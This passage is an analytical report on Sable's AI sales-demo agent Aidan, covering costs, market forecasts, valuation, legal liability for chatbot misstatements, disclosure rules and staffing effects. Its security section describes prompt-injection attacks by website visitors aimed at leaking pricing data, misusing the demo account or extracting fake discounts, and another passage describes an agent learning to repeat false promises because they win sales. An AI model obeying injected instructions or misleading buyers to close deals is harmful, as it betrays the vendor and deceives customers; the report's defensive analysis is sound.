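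Bek also argues that a start-up that sells a tool has to worry that the next AI model will include the same feature. If it sells the work itself, a better model makes its service faster and cheaper. He calls the tool a "copilot", which a professional uses and takes responsibility for, and the service an "autopilot".

Aidan looks like an autopilot, because it runs the call without a salesperson, but it is a weaker fit for Bek's advice on where to start. He recommends tasks that companies already outsource, because those companies accept that an outsider can do the work, have a budget for it and are used to paying for a result. He says that replacing one supplier with another is easy, while replacing employees "is a reorg". Most software companies use their own staff to give demos. Bek's list of promising markets, which runs from insurance broking to management consulting, includes neither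 sales nor product demos, though he calls the list illustrative.

One of his other examples suits Sable better. Large companies negotiate seriously with only about a fifth of their suppliers, because the rest aren't worth an employee's time. An AI agent could take on this neglected work without displacing anyone. Software companies also have small prospects who never get a personal demo, and Sequoia's wish to reach "every prospect" is about them. But no existing budget pays for those demos.

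Bek wasn't the first investor to make the general argument. *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (Garg and Gupta, 2025) had described thousands of start-ups selling agents to replace workers, including sales development representatives. With so many sellers, prices may fall far below a salary. Beliūnas (2026) objected to Bek's essay that companies spend only $0.03 on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, replacing all six dollars of services would bring AI companies 18 cents, less than the one dollar that already goes on software. The ratio may not hold for demos, and 1mind's six-figure contracts suggest that some clients pay much more, but a large wage bill doesn't guarantee a large market for the software that replaces it.

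### What a 20-minute call might cost

Sable hasn't published its cost per session, but other companies' price lists from late 2026 allow a rough estimate. OpenAI gives developers this formula for a voice agent:

total cost = minutes × voice price per minute + cost of the models and tools behind the voice

**Voice.** OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for a full-duplex voice model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026), so a 20-minute call costs $1.00, including silences and time the buyer spends waiting for a page. Google charges $0.005 a minute for its Gemini 3.1 Flash Live model to listen and $0.018 a minute for it to speak, so the same call would cost about $0.28 if Aidan talks for half of it.

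Voice used to cost more. *Realtime API cost anomaly*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a 15-minute session with an older model that cost about $6.50, mostly for audio input. OpenAI's older voice models reprocess the whole conversation before each reply, so later replies cost more.

GPT-Live-1 can't take in images or video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, so a second model would have to watch the screen. Google charges $0.002 a minute for images or video, or $0.04 for the call.

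**Choosing clicks.** Suppose Aidan takes 60 actions, and for each one a model reads 10,000 tokens of screenshot, instructions and history and writes 200 tokens. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model, so the 60 actions would cost $1.32. They would cost $6.60 with the more capable GPT-6 Astra and about 7 cents with the small GPT-6 Luna.

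**The virtual machine.** Browserbase, which rents out browsers for AI agents, charges $0.12 an hour, and Cloudflare charges $0.09 plus a fee for running many at once. At those rates, 20 minutes costs $0.03 or $0.04. A LiveBox may cost more because it also has to stream its screen to the buyer, but even ten times the price would add less than $0.40.

| | Cheapest models | Middle case | Most capable model |
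|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | $0.28 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Watching the screen | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Choosing 60 actions | $0.07 | $1.32 | $6.60 |
| Hosted browser | $0.03 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Total | $0.42 | $2.40 | $7.68 |

The design of the system could change these totals a lot. If Aidan sent GPT-6 Sol a full 10,000-token request every second to monitor the buyer, the input alone would cost $24. Using a cheap model to monitor the buyer and call a stronger one when something changes would avoid most of this cost. Stored Skills would save money as well as time. However, OpenAI advises developers to compare the cost per successful task, since a cheap model that fails or repeats its work can end up costing more.

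### Staff time and the number of calls

Sable's staff also have to prepare Aidan for each client and keep it up to date. Assume this takes 400 hours in the first year and each hour costs $100 in pay, benefits and overheads. That makes $40,000 per client, to divide among all its sessions:

| Sessions in the first year | Staff cost per session | Total, with $2.40 for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $80.00 | $82.40 |
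| 5,000 | $8.00 | $10.40 |
| 50,000 | $0.80 | $3.20 |

If a solutions engineer also costs $100 an hour and spends 20 minutes on the call and another 20 on preparation and notes, each demo costs about $67. Aidan then becomes cheaper after about 620 sessions a year, or 12 a week. At Consensus's figure of $288 to $330 for a human-run demo, Aidan would become cheaper after only 120 to 140 sessions a year.

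The total depends most on the number of sessions per client. At 5,000 sessions, switching to GPT-6 Astra raises it from $10.40 to $15.68, and doubling the staff hours instead raises it to $18.40. With only 500 sessions, the total is $82.40. The hourly rate hardly affects the break-even point, because a higher rate makes both Sable's preparation and the human demo more expensive. Sable's job advertisement for a platform engineer mentions "thousands of sessions" but doesn't specify a period or a number of clients.

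If Sable charged $20 a session, a client with 5,000 sessions would pay $100,000, leaving Sable $48,000 after computing and staff costs. A client with 500 sessions would pay $10,000 but cost Sable $41,200. This may be why Sable wants clients to do more of the set-up themselves.

The client's savings depend on how many human demos Aidan replaces. If only 500 of the 5,000 visitors would otherwise have had a human demo, the client saves about $33,000 in staff time but pays Sable $100,000, so it needs the other $67,000 from extra sales to break even. Giving every prospect a demo, as Sequoia promises, therefore seems to help Sable's revenue more than the client's savings.

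### The $57 billion forecast

Lazarus put the deal in the context of a market for AI agents worth $9 billion to $10 billion in 2026 and forecast to reach as much as $57 billion by 2031. The Next Web credits the figures to Mordor Intelligence and Coherent Market Insights. Growing from $9 billion to $57 billion in five years would require growth of about 45% a year, or 42% from Mordor's starting figure of $9.89 billion.

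The forecast covers AI agents of every kind, from factory control to loan processing. Mordor divides the market by industry, region and application, but none of its named applications is sales or product demos. The total also depends heavily on definitions. Mordor values the platforms for building agents at $14.62 billion in 2026, more than its figure for the whole agent market. In Mordor Intelligence's *Agentic Enterprise Software*, a third, narrower market grows less than half as fast. Publishers also disagree with each other, as MarketsandMarkets' *Agentic AI Market* and 360iResearch's *Agentic AI Market* show.

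| Forecast | 2026 | Final year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordor, all agentic AI | $9.9 billion | $57.4 billion (2031) | 42% |
| Mordor, development platforms | $14.6 billion | $66.4 billion (2031) | 35% |
| Mordor, enterprise software | $3.1 billion | $7.6 billion (2031) | 20% |
| MarketsandMarkets | about $10.2 billion | $93.2 billion (2032) | 45% |
| 360iResearch | about $8.5 billion | $22.4 billion (2030) | 27% |

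The last two starting figures come from applying each publisher's growth rate to its 2025 estimate. Mordor's main forecast would reach about $40 billion by 2030, nearly twice 360iResearch's. Investors would learn more about Sable's prospects from the number of demos software companies give each year and the price they would pay for each.

### What the sum implies about Sable's value

Sable hasn't disclosed its valuation, so the following is only an illustration. If the $45 million was a single round and bought between 15% and 25% of the company, then Sable was worth between $300 million and $180 million after the deal:

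$45 million ÷ 0.15 = $300 million; $45 million ÷ 0.25 = $180 million

If the $45 million combines a seed round and a Series A, the calculation doesn't work, because the seed investors probably paid less per share.

A venture capital fund expects many of its investments to fail, so it looks for companies that could repay it many times over. Suppose the $45 million bought a fifth of Sable, valuing the whole company at $225 million. For the investors to get back ten times their money, Sable would have to be worth $2.25 billion, or more if later share sales shrink their stake.

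Airtable, which makes software for organising data, agreed to sell itself for about that much in August 2026, according to Newcomer's *SaaS Shudders After Airtable's Humbling Sale to Italian Grim Reaper Bending Spoons*. Its yearly subscription revenue was around $480 million. At $20 a session, Sable would need 24 million sessions a year to match that revenue. But a fast-growing AI company might reach the same value with much less revenue, because Airtable held a lot of cash and sold at a steep discount amid worries that AI will hurt older software companies.

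Newcomer also shows how much the entry price matters. Freestyle Capital first invested in Airtable in 2013, at a valuation below $10 million, and will make more than 55 times its money despite the disappointing sale. It sold many of its shares near the peak in 2021. In the illustration, Sable's investors bought in at over 20 times that early valuation, so Sable has to become far larger to give them an equal return.

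### Was $45 million unusual?

The $45 million was a lot for a company less than a year old, though start-ups raised very different amounts. Marble Cognition, whose agents learn by watching people work, raised $3.75 million in November 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Marble Cognition raises $3.75M for its AI agent workers*). That is one-twelfth of Sable's total. Sable also raised far more than Supersonik's $5 million and slightly more than 1mind's $40 million, although 1mind had been supplying its agent for longer. But Sail Research, which Sequoia also backed, raised $80 million over two rounds.

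These examples can't establish a typical round size for 2026. They mix companies at different stages and in different businesses, and the press is more likely to report large rounds than small ones.

Sable also raised far more than it needed to keep its July team. If each of its roughly 15 employees cost $300,000 a year, an assumption that allows for high San Francisco salaries, $45 million would pay them for ten years. The investors presumably expect Sable to spend the money much faster, on engineers, computing and the staff who prepare Aidan for new clients.

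## What can go wrong in an unsupervised sales call, and who is liable?

In Sable's release, Nim Ravid promises that Aidan works "without a human in the loop." That would let a buyer get a demo at midnight, but nobody from the vendor would be there to correct a mistake.

Suppose Elena, the clinic manager in the invented call, asks whether the scheduling software can send hours to her accountant's payroll program. It can't, but Aidan says it can. Aidan also tells her she will get 20% off if she signs by Friday, a discount the vendor has never offered. Elena cancels her old software and signs up.

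Human salespeople overpromise too, but Aidan could give the same wrong answer to every buyer who asks about payroll until somebody notices the error and corrects the Brain, its store of product knowledge.

### Does the vendor have to keep Aidan's promise?

Elena could argue that the payroll link and the discount were part of the deal, so the vendor must provide them or compensate her. She could also argue that the vendor carelessly gave her false information and owes her whatever she lost by relying on it. The best-known chatbot ruling is based on the second argument.

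Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could book first and apply for the lower rate within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out such refunds after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, and Air Canada refused.

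The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost something as a result.

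Air Canada suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Elena could easily show that Aidan's answer was false and that it cost her money. It would be harder to show that she reasonably relied on it. The tribunal based the airline's duty on its relationship with a consumer, and a court might expect a company with 140 staff to test the payroll link, or at least get written confirmation of it, before giving up its old software. The result would also depend on how carefully the vendor had tested Aidan.

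Even if she won, she might not get the payroll link. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and it compared the price paid with the market value. If Elena paid $12,000 for software that would sell for $10,000 without the link, that method would give her $2,000. She might also claim the cost of switching, depending on local law.

As Business Law Today pointed out, *Moffatt* isn't a court decision, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The airline also defended itself badly, relying on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

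### An invented discount

The discount raises a question of what lawyers call apparent authority. In many legal systems, a company is bound by a deal its agent had no permission to make if the company's own conduct led the customer to believe the agent had permission. A vendor that puts Aidan on its website to lead sales calls gives buyers some reason to trust what Aidan tells them about prices, and Sable's term "AI employee" strengthens the buyer's argument.

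The size of the discount matters, because buyers know salespeople have limits. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal post on apparent authority, describes a customer who got a chatbot to produce a coupon code for 80% off. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who has to work around the checkout has good reason to suspect the offer isn't real. Elena's 20% with a Friday deadline sounds like an ordinary sales offer, so she would have a better case.

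A company may honour a chatbot's offer even if the law doesn't require it to. In 2026 a Toronto car dealership's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car. He asked for more, and a salesperson then told him that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay $20,000. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, by the UCDA, an association of Ontario car dealers, argues that there was no contract because a counteroffer rejects the original offer. The association naturally sympathises with dealers, but that is a standard rule of contract law. The dealership paid the price its chatbot had offered after reporters took up the story, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026).

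A Chinese court reached a different result from *Moffatt*. In June 2025, a user asked a general AI app about university admissions and got a false campus address. The app insisted it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited him to sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case in January 2026. According to Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI system can't act as anyone's agent and that its promise didn't bind the company behind it. A provider is liable only if it was at fault, for example by failing to warn users about errors.

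This is of limited help to Elena's vendor because the Hangzhou court also relied on the developer not having authorised the app to speak for it, as Sixth Tone reported. A company that uses Aidan to answer buyers' questions has authorised it to do at least that. A Chinese court might still refuse to enforce the discount, but it would have to look closely at what the vendor did to prevent false answers.

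### Contracts between companies

Business software contracts often contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the written contract replaces anything said beforehand. If Elena signed such a contract and it mentioned neither the payroll link nor the discount, she would probably struggle to enforce them. She might also struggle to recover her losses if the contract limited the vendor's liability. Moffatt didn't face this obstacle, because Air Canada never produced its terms.

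Many courts won't let a company use these clauses to escape liability for fraud. If the vendor knew that Aidan kept inventing a payroll link and left it running because sales were good, Elena could argue that the false claim was no longer an innocent mistake.

Her claim would also be stronger because Aidan's answer was specific. Courts usually excuse vague praise ("the best scheduling software in the world") as puffery, but whether two programs exchange data is a matter of fact. The same distinction applies to how AI companies describe their products. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports a Delaware ruling under which a company could be liable for fraud if it attracts investors by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

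Elena would normally claim against the scheduling company, because it sold her the software. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But this guidance covers sales to consumers, so it wouldn't protect Elena as a business buyer. It also isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC noted in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

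The scheduling company might then try to recover its loss from Sable. Its chances would depend mainly on their contract, and Sable hasn't published its terms.

### Is the Air AI case relevant?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI in August 2025. Air AI sold business coaching and a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that the company had misled small businesses about how much they would earn, how well the product worked and whether they could get their money back. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

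In the March 2026 settlement, Air AI agreed to an $18 million judgment and a ban on marketing business opportunities. Its operators couldn't pay the full judgment, so the FTC suspended most of it and required $50,000.

The FTC's case concerns what people at Air AI told their own customers, not what a bot told a buyer, so it doesn't settle whether Elena's vendor is responsible for Aidan's answers. It is more relevant to how Sable advertises Aidan. One complaint, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), was that Air AI promised a product that took little effort, but buyers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. Sable also tells clients that deployment is simple, but its own staff do much of the preparation, and nobody has accused it of deceiving clients.

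The case also shows that the FTC will act on behalf of business customers, at least small ones. The general US ban on deceptive trade practices covers false statements about a product, whether a person or a program makes them. But the FTC would be more likely to pursue a vendor that misled many buyers than one disputed demo.

### Does Aidan have to tell Elena that it is an AI?

The European Union generally requires an AI agent such as Aidan to disclose that it is an AI. This duty, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, and national authorities can enforce it, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed a different set of rules, for "high-risk" AI systems. The disclosure duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

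Providers of an AI system that talks directly to people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The law protects "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, whether or not they are consumers. If Elena's clinics were in Madrid, it would cover her even though she was buying for her employer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include AI agents supplied to professional users and companies, and providers outside the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

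Elena must be told clearly, by the start of the conversation at the latest, that she is talking to an AI, so a line in the website's terms would probably not be enough. The rule has an exception for cases where this is obvious, but the law firm William Fry describes it as narrow, and a voice that could pass for a person makes it harder to use. An opening sentence from Aidan and a label in the window would cost Sable almost nothing.

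Sable is probably the provider, because it developed Aidan and supplies it under its own name. A client could also become a provider if it modified the system and offered it under its own brand. It is less clear whether adding a Brain full of the client's documents counts as modification. The guidelines give new training data as an example of modification, but Sable may only be letting an unchanged model retrieve text from those documents.

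Two other parts of Article 50 could affect Aidan. Providers must add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated sound and video, subject to the exception for older systems that Goodwin mentions. Companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. Sable says Aidan measures "engagement", which could involve emotion recognition if Aidan judged from Elena's voice or face that she was bored, but not if it only counted clicks and questions.

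The United States has no general federal equivalent, and state laws differ:

- California's law on bots, in effect since 2019, forbids using one to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. Its wording isn't limited to consumers, but it requires an intention to mislead, and a clear disclosure protects the company.
- Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires a notice if an AI chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human.
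- Utah generally requires a business to admit to using AI when a customer in a consumer transaction clearly asks.

The laws of Maine and Utah would therefore probably not help Elena, but California's might. A vendor that sells nationwide would find it easier to tell everyone.

### Does persuasion cost accuracy?

An agent that wins more sales may also make more false claims to buyers. The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive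 also made their claims less accurate.

A smaller experiment the same year more closely resembled a sales call. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while talking to either an AI model or a person who was paid extra for persuading them. The AI was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards both correct and wrong answers.

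Neither experiment tested software buyers, who can try the product and ask colleagues before they pay, and the models are now old. Still, a similar trade-off could easily appear in sales. Sable says Aidan learns by capturing "successful interaction patterns". If success means a booked meeting, the call in which Aidan invented the payroll link was a success, and the system could learn to repeat it. Sable also says Aidan improves its accuracy, but it hasn't explained what happens when accuracy and success conflict. A client could reduce the risk by counting a sale as a success only after someone has checked what Aidan promised or the customer has stayed for several months.

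### Recording Elena, and reusing older calls

Aidan processes Elena's voice to answer her, and the system presumably stores at least a transcript, since Sable's tools let clients study past sessions. US federal law usually allows a recording if one participant consents, but California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. A vendor can't always tell where a website visitor is, so asking every visitor for consent before the call begins is safest. The request could go in the same opening message as the AI disclosure.

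Sable builds the Brain partly from recordings of a client's best sales calls, Lazarus reported. Those recordings include buyers, who may have discussed their budgets or complained about their current suppliers. They may have been told only that the call was being recorded "for training purposes", which most would have taken to mean training staff. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and has to consider whether a new use is compatible with the reason it collected the data. Permission to record a call therefore doesn't automatically cover using the recording to build an AI agent.

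Sable could also face liability for its own access to the calls. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers sued Google because its AI service had listened to their calls to other companies' customer service lines. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case proceed, reasoning that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. That wasn't a final ruling, but callers in California could make a similar argument if Sable can use one client's calls to improve the agents it sells to others.

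Sable interviews a client's best salespeople, so those employees have interests at stake too. An employer usually has broad rights over what staff produce at work, though privacy law may still limit how it uses recordings of them. Copying a salesperson's voice would be legally much riskier than copying their sales advice, because several US states give people rights over imitations of their voice. Nothing in Sable's public material indicates that Aidan imitates a real salesperson.

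Before uploading old calls, a client could delete names, prices and customers' private details. It could also upload only the salesperson's side of each call, although good answers are less useful without the customer's questions.

### A stranger at the controls

Most AI agents that operate a browser work for the person who gives them instructions. Aidan works for the vendor but takes requests from anyone who opens the window, including people who don't intend to buy. A visitor can talk to Aidan, type into the product and show Aidan things on the screen. Aidan has access to both the product and the Brain.

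This exposes Aidan to prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text or images where an AI agent will read them, to make it follow the outsider's instructions. Language models are vulnerable because they receive their owner's rules, the buyer's words and the contents of the page as one stream of input, and can follow the wrong parts. Ordinary software has similar problems with hostile input, but programmers can often keep commands and data strictly apart.

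Aidan has a harder job than a personal assistant, which can at least trust its user and treat web pages as untrusted. Aidan has to follow the buyer's requests, such as opening the overtime report when Elena asks, but refuse when someone asks for another customer's records.

An attacker might want information from the Brain, which could include the lowest price that salespeople may accept or remarks from other customers' calls. They might also want to use the account in the LiveBox, the virtual machine that Aidan shares with the buyer, if it can send emails or invite new users. A visitor could also push Aidan into promising an absurd discount, then publish the recording.

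Developers have made progress against prompt injection but haven't eliminated it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted to its defences succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. A month earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks had originally been reported to succeed almost none of the time against most of these defences, but attacks tailored to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

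Those results are a year old, and newer models may resist attacks better. Sable hasn't published any tests of Aidan or named the models behind it, so outsiders can't apply another company's test results to Aidan. Even a low failure rate would be a problem if attackers could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An anonymous website visitor can start many sessions unless the vendor limits them.

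### Limiting the damage

No model resists every attack, so a careful client would limit the harm a fooled agent can do. The most useful measures work even if Aidan obeys the attacker completely.

Each buyer should get a fresh virtual machine, which the system deletes after the call. Otherwise the next visitor might find Elena's staff list on the screen, or instructions that an attacker left behind. The demo account should contain invented employees and shifts. It should also lack permission to send emails, export data or change other accounts, and the product itself should enforce those limits. Telling Aidan not to send emails is much weaker protection, because the attacker is trying to make it ignore its instructions.

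The Brain needs similar limits. A client might want Aidan to answer complaints about price the way its best salespeople do, but Aidan doesn't need the lowest acceptable price to do that. During a call, Aidan shouldn't have access to anything the buyer must never hear.

Sable's July advertisement for a platform engineer shows that the company takes some of these risks seriously, since the job includes isolating sessions and setting rules for handling data. But Sable was still looking for its "first dedicated owner" of infrastructure when Aidan was already talking to real buyers, so other engineers must have been doing this work alongside their main jobs. That is normal in a company of 15 people, but a client's security team would want to know how much of the work had been done.

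False promises need a different remedy, because even a perfectly isolated agent can claim a payroll integration that doesn't exist. The client could have Aidan take prices only from an approved list and confirm an integration only if the Brain contains a document about it. For anything else, Aidan would say it doesn't know and pass the question to a person. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to keep a human in the loop. Its examples mostly involve experienced staff regularly reviewing conversations, which they could do after a call, so the advice doesn't necessarily conflict with Ravid's promise.

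Random checks would miss most false promises. Suppose Aidan handles 5,000 calls a year and makes a false promise in 1% of them, or 50 calls. A reviewer who read a random 5% of transcripts would find two or three of those. A better method would be for software to search every transcript for discounts, delivery dates and claims about integrations, and send those passages to a person.

Fortunately, there is usually time for this. The buyer sees a wrong click as it happens, but Elena won't sign until days or weeks after the demo. Many clients will still have a human account executive handle the contract. If that person got a list of everything Aidan had promised, they could tell Elena about the payroll program before she cancelled her old software. This protection disappears if a client lets buyers subscribe straight after the demo.

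Logs also help settle disputes. Moffatt won partly because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A vendor with a full record could show that Aidan never offered a disputed discount, or find out quickly that it did. The record also contains conversations with prospective buyers, so the client has to protect it and eventually delete it.

### What do Sable's security certificates prove?

Zakharov, the chief executive of Sable's rival Naoma, wrote in August 2026 that Sable displays SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 credentials on its website. No other public account supports this, and his doesn't name the auditors. But he has no reason to exaggerate, since his own company was still working towards SOC 2 and he conceded the point to Sable. Sable probably does display the credentials, though a website badge is weaker evidence than the report or certificate behind it.

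| Credential | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's chosen security controls worked over a period | Whether those controls cover the risks of an AI agent |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | Whether a skilled attacker could get in |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages the development and use of AI | Whether Aidan's answers are true |

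The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that all three are voluntary. Type II has a real advantage over Type I. In *You can certifiably trust us*, Hawkins, head of security at CipherStash, explains that his company's Type I audit focused on what it intended to do, while for Type II it had to show that it did those things. CipherStash was advertising its new credential at the time.

Sable's age limits what a Type II report can show. Its auditor probably had at most about ten months to observe between the company's founding and August 2026, and many first reports cover only three to six months. A client should check which period and systems the report covers, and whether those systems include LiveBox. The client should also check that the certifier behind the ISO certificates is accredited, which the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to insist on.

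A company can have a security credential without publishing anything about how its agent behaves under attack. *Browser Use*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of AI agents, lists SOC 2, one such credential, for that company's browser agent, but the compilers found no published safety evaluations, outside testing or technical guardrails for it. Browser Use may have done tests it hasn't published, and nothing indicates that Sable uses its agent.

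A client that wants to know whether Aidan will invent discounts or leak the Brain therefore has to test for both directly. It could hire security specialists to pose as buyers for a week, using the same demo account and Brain that real visitors would get, and ask Sable to fix any problems they find before the window goes on the website.

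## What happens to the people who give demos now?

Sable wants Aidan to take over four jobs: sales development, demos, solutions engineering and onboarding. But it built Aidan for only some of the tasks in each job. Whether people lose work depends on how much time the other tasks take and what employers do with the hours Aidan saves.

### The four jobs, task by task

Sales development includes inbound and outbound work. Inbound staff qualify buyers who make contact themselves, which Aidan can also do. Outbound staff look for companies that have never been in touch and try to interest them. Aidan can't do this because it runs in a window on the client's website, but other AI products can, including AiSDR's.

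The demo specialist's job is the closest match to Aidan's, because much of it is explaining the same features several times a day. The job gets harder when several people from the buyer's company join the call. Elena, the clinic manager in the invented call, might want flexible shifts while her finance director wants less overtime. A good presenter would notice the disagreement and show them something that helps settle it. Neither Sable nor its investors have described Aidan handling a group like this.

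Presenting is only part of a solutions engineer's job. *Sales Engineers*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists eight typical duties, including giving presentations, working out a customer's system requirements with the vendor's engineers, modifying products to suit the customer, and helping to secure and renew orders. Sales engineers may also negotiate the price. If Elena's payroll program needed a custom connection, somebody would have to ask her accountant which file formats would work, find out whether the vendor's developers could produce one, and estimate the cost. There is no public evidence that Aidan can do custom design or negotiate.

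In onboarding, Aidan is naturally suited to guided set-up, such as showing Elena how to add her clinics and invite her staff. Moving years of old records into the new system and winning over a clinic manager who prefers her spreadsheet are different kinds of work. These problems matter to sellers too. *Sales Representatives of Services, Except Advertising, Insurance, Financial Services, and Travel*, from the US occupational database O*NET OnLine, gives solving clients' problems after the sale an importance score of 85, slightly above answering questions about services and prices.

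A list of tasks can't be converted directly into a number of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ranks occupations by how much AI could help with their tasks in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, but warns that exposure doesn't imply job loss. The five underlying studies treat tasks as independent, but a solutions engineer often learns what to design by watching a buyer react to a demo. If Aidan gives the demo, the engineer may need another meeting to learn this. The studies could also understate exposure, because the theoretical ones assume AI no better than that of mid-2023 and most of the five deal only with language.

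### Ravid's "win-win" and Jain's "Day 1 employees"

Nim Ravid, Sable's chief executive, calls the change a "win-win". As Lazarus summarised his argument, buyers get a patient expert whenever they want one, and employees manage fleets of AI teammates instead of repeating the same explainer calls. Many presenters would probably be glad to give up those calls.

Lazarus also named job displacement as an obstacle for Sable. One possible reason is that Sable builds the Brain partly from interviews with a client's best salespeople, who may hold back if they think they are training a replacement. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 16% of workers were very or extremely worried about losing their job to AI within a year, and another 40% had at least some concern, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*.

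Ravid's argument also depends on how many managers a fleet of agents needs. Vercel, which provides hosting and tools for web developers, had ten people handling inbound sales enquiries. It hired three engineers, who spent six weeks recording how the best of the ten worked and built an agent to copy that person. The agent filters out spam, researches each company, drafts a reply and sends support requests to the right team. One person now supervises it, and the other nine moved to outbound sales, according to Head Topics' *バーセル、AIエージェントで営業部署を効率化し人員を大幅削減*, a Japanese summary of a Business Insider interview with Vercel's chief operating officer.

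This partly supports Ravid, since Vercel found other work for all nine. But only one of the ten became a manager of AI. The nine could move because Vercel wanted more outbound selling, and a company with shrinking sales might have dismissed them. According to International Business Times UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that businesses facing weak demand may automate faster to save on wages.

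Arvind Jain, the chief executive of Glean, doubts that agents are ready to replace experienced people. In November 2026, he compared them to "Day 1 employees" and said that "nobody's anywhere close" to that point, Kesslen reported. Agents lack tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. Six months earlier, Jain had said he wasn't seeing any role disappear at the large enterprises Glean works with, according to Business Today's *'AI can't replace humans'*.

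Jain's objection applies well to custom design and to the buyer's internal politics. It is weaker for routine demos, where Sable tries to capture tacit knowledge from recorded calls and interviews, and Vercel's agent took over most of the work of ten people. The objection is also not very reassuring for beginners, because an agent that performs like a new recruit would compete most directly with them.

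### Fewer staff, or more demos?

In its funding announcement, Sable promises a kind of personal service that companies used to reserve for "a small fraction of customers", which would mean extra demos for customers who never got one. But in the same release, 8VC's Joe Lonsdale praises the automation of customer-facing work, which suggests Aidan could also take over demos that people give now.

Suppose a vendor gets 1,000 demo requests a month. Its solutions engineers give demos to the 200 largest prospects, and the other 800 get a video. Each demo takes 40 minutes including preparation, so the 200 demos take about 133 hours, a little less than one full-time job. If Aidan takes over those demos and nothing else changes, the vendor could employ one fewer solutions engineer.

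Now suppose Aidan gives all 1,000 demos. Some of the 800 buyers who used to get a video will become serious customers and need a person for a contract, a data transfer or a custom connection. If each of them needs three hours, helping 45 of them, or about 5.6% of the 800, would take 135 hours. That is more than the 133 hours saved by no longer having people give first demos, so the vendor would need more staff time than before.

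Those 45 customers also have to pay enough to justify an engineer's time. Three hours might cost $300, which makes sense for a customer like Elena, who pays $12,000 a year. For a single dentist paying $300 a year, the vendor would probably leave everything to Aidan. Giving demos to the smallest customers could therefore help them without creating much work for people.

The vendor's records would show which effect was stronger. If Aidan mainly served additional buyers, human-run demos would stay level while the total rose, and the vendor would keep filling vacancies. If Aidan mainly replaced staff, human-run demos would fall and managers would leave posts empty when people quit. The number of Aidan's buyers that were previously too small to qualify for a human demo would also be useful evidence. No public account gives these figures for Notion or Decagon.

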